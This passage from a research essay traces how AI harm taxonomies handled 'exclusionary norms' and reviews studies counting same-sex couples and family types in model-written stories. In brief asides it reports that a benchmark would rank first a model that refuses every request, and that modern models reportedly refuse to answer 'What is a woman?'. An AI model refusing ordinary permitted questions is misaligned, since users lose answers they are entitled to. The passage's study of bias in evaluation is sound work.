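Wang and colleagues also left out lower performance, which supports this explanation, since asking whether dolphins are fish is equally harmless. Toxic language fits the explanation less well, because they kept that category even though its sample question in the 2021 report ("What should I do tomorrow?") was just as innocent. They could keep it because they redefined it around users who intend to insult or offend, whereas the original worry was a model that turns abusive without provocation.

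They could have converted exclusionary norms in a similar way. A prompt such as "Why can't a single mother and her son be a real family?" contains an assumption the model can refute, and the benchmark credits refutations. But they would probably have filed such a prompt under discrimination, and it would test something else, because a model can reject an openly hostile claim about single mothers and still leave them out when the prompt doesn't mention them. The format therefore explains why the original question is missing but only partly explains why the whole category is.

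Meta's LLaMA-2 gave three harmful responses to the 939 prompts, none of them in the area whose title includes "Exclusion". It therefore got a perfect score in that area, even though the benchmark never tested for exclusionary norms. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that a model that refused every request would rank first.

### From exclusion to representation

Within DeepMind, the idea outlasted the name. Several of the taxonomy's authors also worked on *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022), a guide to designing better tests. Its main text never mentions exclusionary norms, but a passage on "marking" describes the same unmarked default, in which readers assume "the man" is straight unless a writer adds "gay". The paper also raises a practical problem that the taxonomy had missed. Comparing how likely a model is to write "gay marriage" and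 "straight marriage" may be meaningless, because hardly anyone writes "straight marriage". A model could produce the first phrase a hundred times as often as the second and still use "marriage" by default to mean a man and a woman.

Rauh and colleagues also separate instance harms, which a single output can cause, from distributional harms, which appear only across many outputs. Their example of a distributional harm is a model that calls doctors "he" more often than any other pronoun, although each "he" is unobjectionable on its own. Exclusionary norms can cause both kinds of harm. A tester can judge a definition of the family from one answer, but has to count the couples across many stories to find out whether the model leaves some kinds out. Of the 17 benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues reviewed, only four dealt with instance harms, and one of those was Solaiman and Dennison's set of questions.

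A year later, DeepMind's own list no longer used the name "exclusionary norms". *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new taxonomy that also covers images, audio and video. Its first area, "Representation & Toxicity Harms", includes "under-, over-, or misrepresenting certain groups". Lower performance is still a separate entry, called "unfair capability distribution".

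The example they chose for the new area illustrates an exclusionary norm better than anything in the two earlier versions. They credit Qadri and colleagues with finding that an image generator asked for "a house of worship" produced only Christian churches. The system returned the dominant version of a general term and left out mosques, temples and synagogues, just as the invented dialogue did with families. The category acquired this real example, which involved images rather than text, at about the time its name was dropped.

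The problem is also harder to avoid in pictures. Weidinger and colleagues discuss the word "wedding", which a writer can use without describing the event. A picture of a wedding has to show particular clothes, objects and people, even if the request didn't mention them. A chatbot can say that weddings differ between cultures. An image generator could offer several pictures, but each would still show a particular idea of a wedding.

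An advantage of the broader heading, "representation", is that it covers the family definition, the missing female villains and the churches without requiring anyone to separate stereotyping from exclusion, a distinction that was never clear. But good coverage of one topic under the heading can hide neglect of another. Weidinger and colleagues collected every evaluation of generative systems that they and their reviewers knew of by October 2023 and found 83 for representation harms. Fourteen of these measured links between occupations and two genders, and several others looked only at binary gender or skin colour. Weidinger and colleagues found gaps in coverage of age, religion, disability, nationality and social class. A developer could run many of these tests and report good results on representation without finding out how the model defines a family.

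### Assessing a particular system

Some critics thought taxonomies like this were unsuited to judging individual products. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) calls the 2022 paper and similar lists "invaluable for mapping the harm landscape but too broad for individual risk assessments", because the same behaviour can be dangerous in one setting and trivial in another. False information, for instance, may be a high risk when people ask about politics and a low one in creative writing.

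The criticism applies especially to exclusionary norms. A narrow idea of the family would do obvious damage in software that helps a housing office decide who counts as a household, but very little in a tool that summarises meeting notes. A setting that is low-risk for one type of harm can also be high-risk for another. False information is mostly harmless in fiction, for example, but fiction may be one of the worse settings for a narrow norm. An assessor therefore can't rate a setting as safe in general.

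Weidinger and colleagues would probably accept much of this. The 2022 paper covers only raw language models and mostly sets aside risks that depend on a specific application. That makes it a checklist of things to look for. On that reading, dropping an entry matters because an assessor who works from a later list has one less reminder of what to check.

Records of real harm are unlikely to supply the missing prompt. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents from two public databases, using a scheme based partly on DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one definition includes that the event should be sudden. Li and colleagues point out that harms that build up gradually seldom appear in them. A narrow answer about families is also unlikely to be reported in the news.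 When an incident involved more than two kinds of harm, the researchers recorded only the two most severe, which would rarely include a narrow definition.

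## What tests of newer models have found

Public incident records seldom capture narrow answers, so evidence about newer models has to come from deliberate tests. Testers can ask a model what a family or a couple is, or ask for love stories without describing the couples and count who appears in them. The two methods may well give different results, since a story has to be about particular people.

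### Asking what a family is

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked current models the question in the 2021 report's invented dialogue, though the dialogue would be easy to turn into a real test. The nearest evidence comes from *LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a study of political values. The researchers collected 156,240 responses from six openly available models to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire. They prompted the models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an 18-year-old, a Dane or somebody on the far right. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings to find recurring arguments.

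One recurring argument was that society should recognise love regardless of gender. It came up 59 times in answers from Llama 3 and six times in answers from Llama 2, both made by Meta. One Llama 3 answer included the words "love is the foundation of a family, not gender".

That is nearly the opposite of the invented reply, but it answers a different question. The sentences apparently respond to a statement that same-sex couples in stable, loving relationships should not be excluded from adopting. Since the statement already mentions same-sex couples, a model that includes them in its answer is only following the prompt. Wright and colleagues also separated agreeing from disagreeing responses before they looked for arguments, so the 59 sentences don't show how often Llama 3 disagreed with the statement. All six models also produced a much more traditional argument, that marriage is "a sacred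 institution" and a cornerstone of society. The argument a model gives probably depends a good deal on the statement and on the person it is imitating.

According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Do language models have an issue with gender*, early models answered a similar question, "What is a woman?", with misogynistic stereotypes, while modern ones refuse to answer it. This sweeping description may not fit every current assistant.

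### Asking for a story

In *Generative AI and the politics of visibility* (2024), Gillespie cites DeepMind's 2022 paper and tests for much the same problem. In March and April 2023, Gillespie gave five prompts to ChatGPT, Google Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing AI, 50 times each. One prompt asked for a story in which two people meet, fall in love and live happily ever after. It specified their names, jobs and a shared hobby, but not their genders.

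Of the 198 love stories, 177 paired a character called "he" with one called "she". Another 20 left out some pronouns but otherwise resembled those 177, with couples such as Alex and Lena. One story was clearly queer, fewer than the three that ended with a character's death.

A second prompt asked for a story about an engaged couple whose parents object to the marriage. Of 200 stories, 125 were about a straight couple, 46 were about a presumably straight couple, 28 gave no way to tell, and one was about a clearly queer couple. The story about the same-sex couple was the only one in which the parents objected to the couple's sexuality.

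The stories had equally strong defaults for holidays and jobs. The engagement prompt set the argument at a family gathering on "a significant holiday". Of the 154 stories that named the holiday, 139 were set at Thanksgiving and the rest at Christmas, the Fourth of July or Easter. Only seven of the 376 jobs in the love stories were outside white-collar work. Gillespie wrote the prompts in English from a personal account, so the tools may have adjusted to an American user. Gillespie declines to present the counts as statistical measures, and all four tools have changed many times since the tests.

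Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, tested models of the same generation on a much larger scale. They had ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 write a total of 500,000 very short stories about Americans at school, at work and in relationships. Non-heterosexual couples appeared in fewer than 3 per cent of stories.

Llama 2 was also among the models that produced the argument about love and gender in the political test. The versions and settings may have differed, but this comes closest to showing that a single model can produce text with an inclusive view of couples and still write mostly about one kind of couple. *We Don't Talk About That*, an earlier study of Swedish and English stories by Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, likewise found that models often default to dominant identities.

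Rios-Sialer ran a more controlled experiment on a somewhat newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in late 2024. The prompt asked for a short, realistic love story about a nurse. In four of the five conditions, Rios-Sialer also supplied the story's opening words to see how the rest would change. The model wrote 201 stories in each condition. Three other models classified the nurse as a man or a woman and the couple as different-sex or same-sex, and Rios-Sialer averaged the results, so a score of 0.2 means that roughly a fifth of the stories had the feature being measured.

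| Opening words | Nurse is a woman | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.726 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.033 |
| The same, then "her partner" | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.007 |
| The same, then "their partner" | 0.791 | 0.899 | 0.007 |
| The same, then "his partner" | 0.116 | 0.683 | 0.199 |

The judges found no same-sex couples in the stories generated without opening words. Decoding cannot explain this, because all but one of the stories in each condition came from plain sampling at temperature 1. The narrowness must come from the probabilities themselves, perhaps partly because of post-training. The prompt may also have contributed, since asking for something "realistic" and "grounded" could steer a model towards the typical.

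The words "his partner" raised the same-sex score to about a fifth, though different-sex couples were still more than three times as common. "Her partner" leaves the other person's sex just as open, yet it produced almost no couples of two women. Rios-Sialer concludes that the model links male nurses in particular with same-sex relationships, which is itself a stereotype. Some stories contradicted the cue. One begins with the nurse and "his partner" at the altar, then mentions "her 6 AM shift" and reveals that the nurse is a woman called Sarah who is marrying Marcus.

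### Reading and rewriting

The same assumption can affect how a model interprets text written by someone else. In *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024) changed the speakers' names in film dialogues between a man and a woman, then asked Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, how the speakers were related. The gender test used 271 conversations without giveaway words such as "sir" or "father". The models recognised fewer of the romances when both names belonged to the same gender, and fewest when both were men's names.

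Some of that drop could be reasonable, because most couples are a man and a woman, so two men's names are weak evidence that the speakers are friends or colleagues. The study doesn't separate a sensible adjustment from an excessive one. Sancheti and colleagues also found that a woman's name made a romantic reading more likely even when they hid the other speaker's name, so part of the effect may come from a link between women and romance. The models also weren't especially good at the task. With both names hidden, the smaller Llama 2 model found 69 per cent of the romances and Mistral 7B found only 20 per cent.

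Still, such an error could cost people money. Sancheti and colleagues imagine an advertising system that identifies married couples from their social media messages and offers them cheap home loans. Same-sex couples the system failed to recognise would not see the offer.

Rewriting is a cleaner test because the new version should claim only what the original supports. In April 2025, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts as journalism or comedy for *ProText* (2026). In one text, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband". GPT-4o changed this to "her husband", which makes Eli a woman. In another, the writer is about to marry Kelsey and can't wait to "call her my wife". In Gemini's version, Kelsey makes "an honest man" of the writer, though the original never gave the writer's gender.

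GPT-4o, however, kept the writer's gender open when it rewrote a similar announcement about a bride called Joselyn. Kotek and colleagues give no separate rate for changes that made a couple heterosexual. Those changes and several other kinds of error, such as reading a singular "they" as a plural, together affected 2.2 per cent of the data. The problem therefore looks uncommon, but many of the texts don't mention a couple, so it may be more common in those that do.

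These few examples are in some ways stronger evidence of an exclusionary norm than hundreds of love stories. A storyteller has to invent a couple and may choose a man and a woman. Someone rewriting Kelsey's announcement is not free to invent the couple. If the writer is a woman, the new version misstates her life, and the fact that most brides marry men does not excuse the error.

### Asking for a same-sex couple

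Users can get a different couple by asking for one. The tools produced a story about two men who fall in love every time Gillespie requested it. Gillespie thinks this only partly solves the problem, because representation also matters for readers who would never ask, including those who are indifferent or hostile to gay people. Many users will also accept the first story they get, since one about a man and a woman meets their request and nothing in it suggests that the couple could have been different.

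Responses to requests for stories about same-sex couples have improved, at least on the surface. In *Safe but scripted*, Lai (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 ten prompts about everyday romance, each in versions for two men, two women, and a man and a woman. Lai found no overt bias in the 120 stories, such as treating a same-sex relationship as less serious. But the stories followed a different script for each type of couple: two women offered each other an emotional refuge, two men planned a future together, and a man and a woman had a traditional romance, which Lai calls the "Default Template".

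These patterns are one study's interpretation of a small collection, with one story for each combination of model, prompt and couple. *Unequal Voices* (2025) reports a similar contrast in practical writing by Llama 3.3. In its text about housing, the most distinctive words for queer people included "pronouns", "supportive" and "discrimination", while those for people the prompt identified as not queer included "noisy". In the DeepMind taxonomy, this contrast is closer to stereotyping than to exclusion, though a group is only partly included if it appears in only one kind of story.

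Sexuality is also only part of what the invented family answer left out. Nobody seems to have counted how often single parents, for example, appear when a prompt doesn't specify the type of family. The closest study is *Purdah and Patriarchy* (Rinki, Raj and colleagues, 2025), which had mT0-xxl, an open model from 2022, write in ten South Asian languages about people whose religion, marital status and number of children the prompts specified. It then searched the text for 923 culturally loaded terms. In stories, "love" and "happy" were associated with married Hindu men, "lonely" with single men, and "isolate" with single Muslim mothers. The study tested how the model describes single mothers when told to write about them, so it doesn't show whether the model would include one without being asked.

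The four models Lai tested, released between late 2024 and August 2025, are the newest in any of these tests. Lai's prompts named the type of couple, so the results don't show which type the models default to. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to be the most recent model for which anyone has counted those defaults, and no comparable count appears to exist for a model released in 2026.

### How many would be enough?

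Whether one queer love story in 198 is too few depends on the number it should be compared with. A model that makes the couple a man and a woman in nearly every story gives a false picture, even though most real couples are a man and a woman. The objection that this default is accurate and needs no correction seems right only for a single story.

Same-sex couples appeared in the stories less often than even a small share of real couples would predict. If 3 per cent of couples were of the same sex, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 12 of the 398 stories from Gillespie's two romantic prompts should feature such a couple, but only two clearly did. About six of Rios-Sialer's 201 stories without opening words should also feature one, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 450.

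Shieh and colleagues compared stories written by five models with United States census data. They divided each group's share of the characters or couples in the stories by its share in the census, so a ratio of 1 means proportional representation. The median ratio across the models was 0.28 for couples of two women and 0.04 for couples of two non-binary people. The real gap may be wider, because the census undercounts minorities.

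The American census is a suitable baseline for their prompts, which asked for stories about Americans. It is less clearly suitable for Gillespie's prompts, which mentioned no country, and a worldwide figure would be hard to agree on. Stories that matched the population would also only reproduce existing proportions, and many readers want something else from fiction.

Published stories are another possible yardstick, and perhaps a more natural one for a program that writes stories. Gillespie asks how many books on a shop's young adult shelves are about queer couples, but does not count them. However, existing fiction may leave out same-sex couples. The set of film dialogues that Sancheti and colleagues used for testing contained no romantic conversations between characters of the same gender, so a model that matched it perfectly would never write a same-sex couple.

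A third comparison is with what people write when given the same open request. Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, asked people to continue short stories on their phones, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. One story began with either Joe or Sherry being "happy to be marrying". Without suggestions, people gave Joe a bride 12 times as often as a groom, and gave Sherry a groom 5.67 times as often as a bride. That means about 8 per cent of Joe's weddings and 15 per cent of Sherry's were same-sex, among the stories that made the partner's gender clear.

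| Source | Writer | Task | Same-sex couples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie | Chatbots, 2023 | Love story | 1 of 198 |
| Gillespie | Chatbots, 2023 | Engagement story | 1 of 200 |
| Rios-Sialer | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Love story about a nurse | 0 of 201 |
| Baumler and Daumé | People without AI | Joe's wedding | about 8% |
| Baumler and Daumé | People without AI | Sherry's wedding | about 15% |

Only 74 people wrote without suggestions, and each got one of the two openings, so these percentages probably come from only a few weddings. The tasks also differed. Even so, the human writers departed from their own strong default far more often than the chatbots did.

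Parity would set a much higher target, with same-sex couples in half of all love stories. Baumler and Daumé use parity as a benchmark in parts of their analysis, but say that other definitions of fairness may be reasonable and leave the choice to future work. Parity is easier to defend for the gender of a fictional doctor than for couples, where it would be far from nearly every reader's experience.

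Gillespie argues that no rate is correct and any choice will be political, but that the more serious problem is that design teams at a handful of companies get to choose. That seems right for future targets. The choice matters less for judging the existing results, because the counts fall short of the census, of what people wrote and of an equal split. They would be acceptable only by a standard as narrow as the film dialogues.

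### Correcting too far

When developers try to remove a default, the model's output can become worse or just strange. Gillespie's last prompt gave no pronouns and asked for a sketch of Riley, who was bullied at school. Of 198 responses, 90 used "they" and 52 avoided pronouns almost entirely, often by repeating the name in sentence after sentence. Twice, Bing wrote that Riley had locked "Rileyself" in the bathroom. Gillespie takes this as an almost certain sign that the developers intervened deliberately. The intervention had a limited effect, since none of the responses gave Riley's gender identity as the reason for the bullying.

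A correction for gender bias can also hide the people it should help. Kotek and colleagues found that a model sometimes replaced "he" with neutral wording, as it did for a male florist and a male hairdresser. They saw this only where the person's gender went against the stereotype or the job had no strong stereotype. The neutral wording therefore removes men from jobs that people associate with women but leaves stereotypical cases unchanged. The researchers suspect that developers have tuned models against familiar tests, many of which concern occupations, and that the improvement has not spread to titles and words for relatives.

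Users may also resist a correction. In one condition, Baumler and Daumé had their model suggest only words that would make the wedding same-sex. People still gave Joe a bride three times as often as a groom, and Sherry a groom 1.44 times as often as a bride. A developer who wanted the finished stories to match a target share of women, for example, would have to set the share in the suggestions much higher. The researchers estimate that 52.2 per cent of suggested detectives would have to be women for women to make up 26.3 per cent of detectives in the stories, which is their share of the job in the United States.

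Gillespie suggests that a chatbot could instead ask the user about the characters before it starts writing. The question would remind people that they have a choice, and the developer wouldn't have to set a rate. But the couple's sex is only one of the details to be decided. If a tool also asked about race, religion, age, disability and income before every bedtime story, its users would soon switch to one that didn't.
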